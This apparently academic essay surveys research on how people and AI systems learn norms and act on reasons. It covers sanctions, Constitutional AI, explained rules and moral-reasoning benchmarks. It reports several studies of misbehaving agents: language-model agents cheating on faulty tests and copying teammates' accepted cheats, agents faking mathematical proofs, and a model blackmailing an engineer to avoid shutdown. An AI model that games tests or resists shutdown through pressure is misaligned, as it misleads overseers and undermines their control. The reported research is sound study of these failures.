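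People also learn from sanctions directed at others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make this central to their account of norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define a *sanction* as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, and a *convention* as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. They call behaviour normative if a society-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Gossip about a president can therefore change what listeners think a president is allowed to do, even if the president never hears it.

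On this theory, people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text. The brain combines the present situation with relevant memories and fills in what someone like this person would do. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to sanctions in these terms. In simplified form, let p(a | m) be the probability that an agent does *a* when it has memories *m*. Let m′ be the same memories, except that somebody disapproved when *a* was done before. The agent is sensitive to this sanction if

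p(a | m′) < p(a | m).

An experimenter can easily change the text given to a language model, which is the equivalent of editing a person's memories more precisely than anyone can.

The theory separates deciding from justifying. Researchers asked Jain worshippers in India why they placed a flower on an idol. Some said it was to become pure like a flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and some said it had no meaning and was simply what Jain worshippers do. According to Leibo and colleagues, the worshippers may have needed no reason until someone asked for one.

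They also treat other people's disapproval as itself a reason not to do something. This is true of some etiquette, but disapproval of theft seems to depend on there already being a reason not to steal. People usually disapprove of theft because of what it does to the owner, and would think their disapproval mistaken if it harmed or wronged nobody. The man who entered the burning house for praise was also responding to approval, which is what seemed wrong with his motive.

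Leibo and colleagues can reply that people stop thinking about approval once they have absorbed a norm. A committed vegetarian ignores a sale on meat without having to imagine her friends' reactions. But she could absorb a cruel norm the same way, so the theory needs something more to explain how people come to think a norm they grew up with is wrong.

### Institutions that machines could consult

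Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, develop a similar view of norms into a research agenda for AI. They argue that a stable social order depends on ordinary members being willing to punish the same conduct, so members need a shared way of classifying conduct. Small groups can agree on one by discussion, but larger groups need *classification institutions*, such as courts, to decide unclear cases.

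Hadfield and colleagues expect AI agents that buy, hire and negotiate to need such institutions too, because no set of instructions can cover every situation. For example, an agent that chooses a retailer's suppliers might receive a request from a local politician to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. For such cases, the researchers propose "Model Specification Institutions", in which panels or juries, chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI companies, would maintain written standards, produce training examples and answer agents' questions as they arose.

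Hadfield and colleagues distinguish two properties that an agent would need. The first, *normative competence*, is the ability to achieve one's goals by predicting and avoiding sanctions. This is narrower than the sense philosophers generally give the term, which is the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. The second, *normative compliance*, means keeping to the community's rules even when violations are unlikely to be punished. They measure failures of compliance by *sanction regret*, roughly the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the community's own pattern of conduct would include.

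Suppose two purchasing agents each handle 1,000 orders. One breaks a rule on 50 orders that nobody will ever audit, and the other never breaks it. Both avoid every penalty, so they may be equally competent. But if full compliance means no violations, the first agent has a sanction regret of 50 and the second has none (ignoring the discount that the full formula applies to later acts).

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay connects sanction regret to Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody would blame them. Sanction regret captures only part of this idea. It counts only acts, so an agent that complies from habit scores as well as one that complies because it considers the rule fair. It also takes the community's rules as given, so refusing to obey an unjust rule would count against an agent. Hadfield and colleagues say that agents will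 need to be able to tell deliberate challenges to a norm from misbehaviour, but sanction regret doesn't measure this ability.

### Cheating among language-model agents

Language-model agents can pick up one another's conduct without further training. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes a team of agents meant to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The team then "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

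Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. Agents that couldn't complete the task as specified had to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

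Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

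Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may just learn a working method from the record. Changing the label while keeping the code the same helps to separate the two. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that permission matters. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

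68 per cent is still a very high rate for a cheat recorded as penalised, which suggests that having a method matters too. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Treating acceptance as permission was a mistake. According to the record, "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests, so the label was no evidence that anyone had waived the rule. An agent that understood this should have disregarded the label when deciding whether it could cheat. A note that the test was faulty made this easier to see, and it reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent in the older model gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna.

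The "accepted" label also weakened the effect of good advice. In one experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when another teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

The agents don't seem to have adopted a lasting new norm. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39 against 32 per cent).

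People also break rules more readily when they see others getting away with it, even though they may still think breaking them is wrong. So Vaid's experiments are good evidence about what influences these agents' conduct but weak evidence about which concepts they have. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could result from understanding why the rule applied or from a well-trained habit of reporting faulty tests.

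### Predicting sanctions and grasping a norm

A sceptic can object that all these agents learn only what others do, or what others reward and punish, which is different from judging that something ought to be done. The anthropologist, for example, could predict every rebuke the islanders make without sharing their view of what is wrong.

If the objection relies only on the evidence available to the agents, it would also apply to children, who learn rules largely from what people do and how they react, yet end up with the concept *ought*. The simplicity of the agents' mechanism isn't enough to support the objection either. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that much human enforcement is also very simple. On her account, familiar behaviour makes onlookers feel good and therefore friendly, and unfamiliar behaviour has the opposite effect.

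*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". Only the second applies a general standard. It also asks whether fruit flies meet the bar for normativity, since females copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. If such traditions aren't enough, an agent needs more than socially learned conformity, and the sceptic should say what the agent would have to do differently.

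*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how much compliance depends on external reward. This would expose an agent that obeys only when it expects to be caught, but the berry-eaters in the empty room would do well on it. A better test would use cases in which the sanctions don't match the rule. Suppose a bully attacks anyone who eats blue berries, which no rule forbids, while a powerful agent eats taboo berries and nobody dares to punish it. An agent that only predicts sanctions will avoid blue berries and have no objection to the powerful agent. An agent that judges by the rule may also avoid blue berries for its own safety, but it should regard the powerful agent as an offender and the bully's victims as innocent.

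An agent that understands obligations should also recognize excuses. When Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd asked Turkana herders in Kenya about warriors who had contributed little to a raid, the herders were readier to punish a coward than a man who lacked skill. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer could not make a similar distinction between a farmer who tries to pay a cleaner but can't catch it and one who doesn't try.

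Vaid's experiments could also borrow from the study in which children corrected a puppet. Every agent would see the same code with the same label, but half would learn that the teammate's instructions allowed code written to suit the tests. An agent that judges by the rule should call the code a violation only when the rule applied to the teammate. The experimenter would then check whether agents that condemned the code avoided writing such code themselves, even though avoiding it meant failing the test.

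An agent might pass all these tests and still have no view on whether a rule is good. Researchers could test for such a view by changing Köster's world so that pink berries became harmless and purple ones poisonous. An agent that knew only the rule would keep condemning those who ate pink berries, while one that understood the taboo's purpose could argue for moving it to purple berries before any punishments had changed. Köster's agents cannot make arguments, so this test would need agents that can, such as language models.

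## Learning about reasons from text, principles and correction

Köster's agents learned to avoid certain berries without receiving an explanation. People usually give a reason when they teach such a rule, as in "Don't eat the pink ones, they'll make you ill." The listener then also knows what to do if the pink berries turn out to be harmless. Artificial systems can learn from explanations by predicting text that contains them, by training on written principles, or by receiving corrections that state a reason.

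### What it takes to predict an argument

Suppose a story in a language model's pretraining text says that a woman heard pattering and reached for her umbrella, then saw a sprinkler hitting the glass, so she left the umbrella at home. A model that merely associates pattering with umbrellas might give "left" a probability of 0.3 and "took" a probability of 0.7. A model that registers that she has lost her reason for taking the umbrella might give "left" 0.9. The penalty for a prediction, measured in bits, is

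penalty = −log₂(probability of the actual word),

so the first model's penalty is about 1.74 bits and the second's is 0.15. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties. Over millions of passages containing "because", "so" and "but", it therefore favours whatever helps the model to track what supports what.

A model can also reduce the penalty by using shortcuts. "Then she saw" often comes before a change of plan, so a model could learn to predict "left" from that phrase alone. But this shortcut fails when the woman sees a forecast of heavy rain. The more varied the text, the fewer shortcuts work throughout it, though some may still work.

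The training text also contains many bad arguments, and the model has to predict those too. The model need not learn only to argue badly, because people reply to bad arguments. If someone writes that smoking must be harmless because his grandfather smoked until he was ninety, the next person may answer that one lucky man proves nothing. Representing what is wrong with the argument helps a model predict that answer. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) makes a similar point about prejudice. The text presumably contains many examples of people stereotyping others and perhaps fewer of people noticing and correcting it, and a model can learn to do both.

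Delphi, a model that judges everyday actions, was designed to combine many people's verdicts. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) quotes critics who objected that the average of moral judgments "is not inherently correct". The objection is fair, but a text predictor doesn't have to average those judgments. It predicts what a particular speaker will say next, so it can learn how a careful judge reasons even if careless judges are more common.

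A pretrained model may also learn something more general than moral phrases. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, 2026) studied 14 models, some of which had only been pretrained, and found that the components that change a moral answer are also used in judgements about prudence, etiquette, beauty and evidence. But a pretrained model can continue the smoker's argument as readily as the reply to it, so something else has to select the better reasoning.

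### Answer, criticise, revise

Developers can use written principles to make this selection. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A short list of principles, called a constitution, replaces the human ratings that would otherwise tell the model which answers are harmful. In outline, the training works like this:

1. The model answers a request, often one meant to provoke a harmful answer.
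2. It criticises its own answer by a principle from the constitution.
3. It rewrites the answer to meet the criticism.
4. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
5. The model then writes pairs of new answers, and an AI system uses a principle to choose the better one in each pair. A *preference model* learns to score answers in line with these choices, and its scores become the reward in reinforcement learning.

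The principles don't define words like "harmful" or "biased", so the method works only if the model has already learned from text what they mean. Ganguli and colleagues tested this in models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to identify which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

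Without further instructions, the larger models relied more on stereotypes. Asking the largest model not to rely on them reduced its bias score by about 43 per cent, and having it first write about how to avoid them reduced the score by about 84 per cent. The models remained accurate when the description did contain the answer, so they weren't answering "can't be determined" every time.

Another of Ganguli's experiments suggests a shallower understanding. Models advised a law professor on whether to admit students whose descriptions differed only in race. Without special instructions, the largest model was 3 per cent less likely to recommend Black students than white ones. When told that its advice must in no way depend on race, and asked to reason first, the model favoured Black students by 7 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some people might want this as a remedy for past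 injustice, but the prompt did not ask for it. The model seems to have shifted towards the group that people usually want to help when they talk about fairness, without making race irrelevant.

Ganguli and colleagues found the ability to self-correct only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes this threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves.

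Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, studied how little a constitution needs to contain. They trained preference models on two sets of principles. One set targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other expressed in nine ways the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. In the largest models, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some of the traits. The model trained on them was also better at recognising harmful answers in general than one trained on human ratings. But the general principles appeared to work only at 175 billion parameters, and they worked less well on answers in which an AI insists on its own identity. On those, the model preferred the safer answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Kundu and colleagues suggest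 that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

A model that judges power-seeking by whether it is good for humanity seems to apply a general reason to a particular case. However, Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in leaving the model to interpret "good for humanity", because its interpretation depends on its pretraining data and the culture behind them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias may be hard to detect before developers release the model. The assistants trained on this general principle also declined to give opinions on almost anything, including immigration, so some of their good scores may reflect reticence rather than judgement.

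### Rules with their reasons

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, gives reasons for most of its instructions and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand most situations so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the document keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses it to generate training data and rank answers.

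In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give this claim partial support by showing experimentally that an explanation can change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of a small model on documents about an assistant that prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. In one set of documents, the reason was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and in the other, that they are American. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The effect was weaker in copies trained only on the documents.

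In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with a goal would pursue it unethically when given the chance, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar chances reduced this only to 15 per cent. When more of the examples included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

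A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, although it was less like the tests. In these conversations the *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. To produce the advice, a model wrote an answer, reread it beside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. But rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of explanations alone.

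Kutasov and colleagues compared explained conduct with unexplained conduct, whereas Li and colleagues compared explained rules with unexplained ones. Li and colleagues wrote the same five rules in three versions: the rules alone, the rules with the values behind them, and the rules with many detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. Explanations helped most with models that reinterpret a rule to excuse a harmful act. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

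Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no comparable advantage. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from support for America. The resulting models performed about equally well on tests of harmfulness, honesty and ability, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. But the reasons were artificial. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is hardly the main reason to avoid harm. The researchers also trained only one model on each version, so their result is weak evidence that better explanations wouldn't help.

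Anthropic's researchers carried out or supervised these three studies. OpenAI reported less encouraging results in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about good or bad AI behaviour affected a model in situations close to that training, but made no difference when the model worked as an agent.

Developers can also train a model to apply whatever principles it receives, instead of teaching it a fixed set. Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026), in *Reflect*, got models to evaluate, criticise and revise their answers by given principles without training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train this kind of reasoning. On principles absent from training, the trained models' answers won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with answers from models that only had the principles in their instructions. The improvement extended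 to medical and financial principles. This is closer to a general skill of reasoning from principles, though it doesn't include judging whether the principles are good.

### Correcting an agent's priorities

It is hard to find where in a language model one reason outweighs another. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed a reinforcement-learning agent whose reasons are explicit. They used the philosopher John Horty's logic of *default rules*, which apply unless something defeats them. A default rule X → A means that the fact X is a reason to do A. If two rules conflict, the one with higher priority applies, and δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ has priority over rule δ₁.

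The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Suppose it has already learned two rules:

- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait.
- δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them.

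Now one person is drowning, and another is on the bridge, blocking the way to the first. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether any next step would satisfy both rules. To begin the rescue it must move towards the bridge, which waiting forbids, so the rules conflict.
2. Neither rule has priority, so the logic allows the agent to follow either δ₁ or δ₂.
3. The agent chooses at random and happens to choose δ₁. A filter removes the move towards the bridge from its options, and it stands still.
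4. A *moral judge*, which can be a person or a program, tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning.
5. The agent already has δ₂, so it doesn't need a new rule. It gives δ₂ priority over the rule it followed, and now has δ₁ < δ₂.
6. The next time the rules conflict, δ₂ defeats δ₁ and the agent attempts the rescue.

If the agent had not yet learned δ₂, the same correction would have added it. A numerical penalty would show only that standing still was bad, not whether the drowning person, the bridge or something else made it bad.

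The agent can also learn too much from one correction. It ranks the judge's reason above *every* rule it was following at the time, including any that had nothing to do with the conflict, and this new priority is absolute. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that an agent with this priority could justifiably push someone off the bridge to save a person from drowning. That may be right, but the fact "someone is on the bridge" is the same for one person as for five. The agent can't learn from corrections that the number of people matters unless its designers give it a fact that specifies how many people are there.

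Dargasz built the first working version, which learned reasons from corrections and acted on them in initial tests. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the agent was learning a theory that its designer had already written down.

### Learned talk and borrowed reasons

A sceptic could say that texts and constitutions only teach a model to *talk* about reasons, and that Baum's agent acts on reasons that somebody else chose for it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the first complaint in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to an egalitarian charter, and then on 8,192 choices in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the training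 choices with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as before.

The training examples help explain the change in conduct. The 2 per cent in which charter and profit conflicted all favoured profit, and the other 98 per cent gave no information about which should take priority. A sensible learner might conclude that profit comes first in this job. But a learner that had drawn this conclusion should also have stopped saying that it preferred the charter, and the model kept saying so while choosing profit.

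What a model says and how it acts are sometimes linked. Kutasov's advice conversations contained only talk, but they changed what the model did as an agent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when the principles it reports match its behaviour, and the match also improved for principles left out of the training. A model can improve this match by behaving better or by reporting worse principles, so consistency alone does not make its reasons good.

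Baum's agent acts consistently with its statements because the filter removes actions that violate the duties it has settled on. If nobody were drowning, it would wait for the person on the bridge, so it is reasons-responsive within its small world. But its designers decide which facts it can notice and which kinds of action those facts can favour, and it can't ask the judge why rescuing comes before waiting. Children also get many of their reasons from adults, but they can do more with them, such as asking why one takes priority over another.

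Suppose a father tells his daughter not to run beside the swimming pool because the tiles are wet. She can work out from the reason, but not from the rule alone, that she shouldn't run on a wet kitchen floor either and that she may run on the dry lawn. Adults also seem to benefit from explanations. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, cites research in which people complied more consistently with rules they understood than with rules they only knew.

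The daughter has some advantages over a model in training. She already wants to avoid falling, so the explanation connects the rule to something she cares about. She can also object to the rule when the tiles are dry, and her father may let her run. A training algorithm adjusts a model to fit its constitution even if the model could produce a good objection.

These experiments with explained rules mainly measured whether models kept to their rules and values in new situations. Someone who understands the reason for a rule should also be able to tell when it no longer applies. An experimenter could train a model on the rule about running and its explanation, then ask whether running is allowed on wet tiles, dry tiles and an icy path. A model that had learned only the rule would forbid running on the dry tiles and might allow it on the ice.

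Developers have good reason to be cautious about encouraging such exceptions. The daughter argues that the reason for the rule doesn't apply to dry tiles, but a model can use the same kind of argument to excuse a harmful act. To tell a justified exception from an excuse, a model would have to recognise which facts of the case bear on the reason for the rule.

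## Testing whether language models recognise the reasons in a case

Suppose a man takes a stranger's umbrella from a café stand to give to an old woman waiting outside in the rain. It matters that the umbrella isn't his and that the woman is getting wet, but not that the umbrella is green. A *morally relevant feature* is a fact that bears on what someone ought to do in a case. A model that can't find such features can't tell when the reason for a rule applies.

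In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar divides normative competence into *analytical* competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, and *practical* competence, which is acting on them. A person can have either without the other. Someone may know what is right but not want to do it, or be bad at explaining reasons but usually do the right thing. Lazar's research group has mostly studied analytical competence.

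### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

Many earlier tests compared a model's moral verdicts with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that such tests may not measure the reasoning that models need when they give advice or act. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. People also disagree about hard moral cases, so there may be no agreed verdict to compare with. Lazar follows the political philosopher John Rawls in expecting this disagreement to last, and asks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range that a pluralistic society accepts.

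The MINT Research Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action* lists four properties that Lazar's group measures. The case of the umbrella illustrates them:

- **Sensitivity:** the model notices that the umbrella belongs to somebody else.
- **Grounding:** it connects this fact to a reason, such as that the owner will get wet.
- **Justification:** it weighs the owner's loss against the woman's need and reaches a conclusion that follows.
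- **Coherence:** its judgements of different cases fit together. For example, it doesn't become more lenient when the owner is frail too.

Two models could disagree about whether the man may take the umbrella and both do well on these tests. But the tests also would not penalise a model that reasoned well from unpleasant but socially accepted values.

A model might also produce good reasoning by imitation. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They worry about what they call the *facsimile problem*. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains it, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

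Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose such failures, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. An adversarial test might use the well-known story of a man who steals a drug he can't afford for his dying wife, but add that the pharmacist has offered him the drug for free. A model that only repeats familiar discussions might still weigh the theft against the wife's life.

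*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some support to the worry about imitation. Thirteen models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages on a scale of moral development, regardless of their size or the prompt. Some of them also chose actions that didn't match their justifications. The study's term for this is "moral ventriloquism". However, one would expect mature language from any system that learned from text written mostly by adults. The finding shows that moral vocabulary is weak evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that the models lack competence.

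### Finding the relevant features

Written cases usually make tests of sensitivity too easy to pass, because their writers leave out irrelevant details, choose words such as "steal" that show what is at stake, and end by asking what to do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse without this help.

The first experiment used twelve published cases. For each case, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and listed what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three cases each, and the researchers selected the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs, without knowing which came from models, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

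The researchers converted these choices into a coefficient β for each model, setting the human answers at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means judges would prefer its answer to a person's about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people on this task, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

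The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection of stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time no model was significantly better than people at finding the relevant features, and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a β of −0.35, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 41 per cent. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

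Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases make models look better than they are. That is plausible, but the noise may not explain the whole decline. The models also could not have seen the new cases in training, and a different group of people wrote and judged the answers. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public on any task. Either training in philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or untrained judges don't notice when it does. If judges miss expertise in people, their preferences may also be a poor measure of competence in models.

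Lazar's essay says that models are better than humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. Kilov's published results don't support the claim about philosophers. In the experiment that included philosophers, no model significantly outperformed even the public at this task.

### Adding irrelevant details

A later test by Lazar's group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), used a thousand computer-generated cases and no human judges. The cases covered 50 combinations of moral values in four areas of life, from close relationships to public affairs. Each model listed the relevant features of a case, then listed them again after the researchers added a distraction. The distractions included irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes and unrelated chat transcripts. The hardest were details that would matter morally in other circumstances but didn't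 in the case given. Two experts checked 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

According to Lazar, capable models picked out largely the same features with and without the distractions, while the distractions badly disrupted the selections of a model with only half a billion parameters. This is good evidence that the capable models' lists are stable, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because a model could overlook the same important fact both times without being penalised. Lazar also acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

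Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found much larger effects. They collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant distractors, half of them short stories and half pictures. In a typical item, a model reads that you noticed a foul smell and later came across the victim of a hit-and-run. It then has to choose between helping and walking on. The researchers measured how much the distractor changed the probability of each choice.

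In hard dilemmas, the stories changed this probability by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Even in easy cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. When another small model, Gemma 3 4B, judged other people's behaviour, unpleasant stories made it 48 points more likely to call an action wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help.

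The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. Most of the models Shaw tested had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the strongest one. The studies also measured different things. After reading about a foul smell, a model could still list the same features but weigh them differently, and so make a different choice.

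Some of Shaw's models may also have misunderstood the task. When Qwen3 4B reasoned in writing, it considered what somebody in a bad mood would be *likely* to do. A bad smell is relevant to that prediction, but not to what the person ought to do. On the evidence so far, strong models can usually find the relevant features of a written case despite distractions, but it is less certain that their verdicts depend only on those features.

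Real situations don't come as short texts, so Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person video clips with the features that matter in them. This work has no human baseline yet, and Lazar draws no firm conclusion from it about how well models reason from video.

### Marking arguments against experts' criteria

Moral arguments are harder to mark than lists of features. *MoReBench* (2025) marks them using a separate marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person needs advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote the schemes, which contain 23,018 criteria in total.

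Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. Another AI model decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. Two answers that reach opposite conclusions can both score well.

The best models scored about 60 to 70. On average, the models' written reasoning met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about integrating conflicting considerations logically. The criteria about harmful advice are easier to meet, since an answer can satisfy them just by not making a bad suggestion. Scores had no clear relation to performance in mathematics or programming. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because the smaller models wrote out more of their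 reasoning.

A score of 65 can be compared with the scores of experts, who wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55. It is unclear whether the experts did better or worse than the best models, because the published formula gives values from −1 to 1, while the accompanying text describes a scale from 0 to 100. If the experts' scores are on the first scale, they correspond to about 77 out of 100, which is better than the models. If they mean 53 and 55 out of 100, the experts did worse.

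In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the original comparison was unfair because the experts wrote marking criteria while the models wrote essays. A good essay may leave out points that its writer would include in marking criteria. They therefore asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' content the models' criteria covered. The table compares the results with the models' essay scores on the same dilemmas.

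| Model | Experts' content covered by the model's criteria (%) | Score of the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models can identify relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations. The small models' results weaken that evidence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote far worse essays than Gemini 2.5 Pro but covered more of the experts' content. If almost any model can write such a list, models may score well mostly by making general points that suit nearly every dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's list another's would cover.

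The models' criteria also contained 2.26 times as many unique points (those missing from the other side's list) as the experts' criteria. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which points counted as unique, and its own criteria scored highest on this measure. A longer list is also not necessarily better, since part of moral skill is leaving out what doesn't matter.

Zhu and Lazar's criticism of the experts' criteria is more persuasive. They found that 44 per cent of the experts' marking schemes failed *MoReBench*'s own requirement that criteria be general enough. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points, so the original scores probably understated the models' ability. They accept, however, that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound argument. Lazar later claimed that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable",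 but the evidence for this is much stronger for listing considerations than for arguing from them.

### Rules that don't deserve obedience

A rule normally gives people a reason to comply, but some rules do not. For example, if a landlord forbids something he has no right to forbid, his rule does not give tenants that reason. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models take this into account when users ask for help getting around a rule.

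They generated 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to housing associations. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the model should have declined. In the others, the rule had one of four defects:

- The authority had no right to make it.
- Its content was unjust or absurd.
- Somebody was applying it unfairly, for example by changing it retroactively.
- The user had a compelling reason for an exception.

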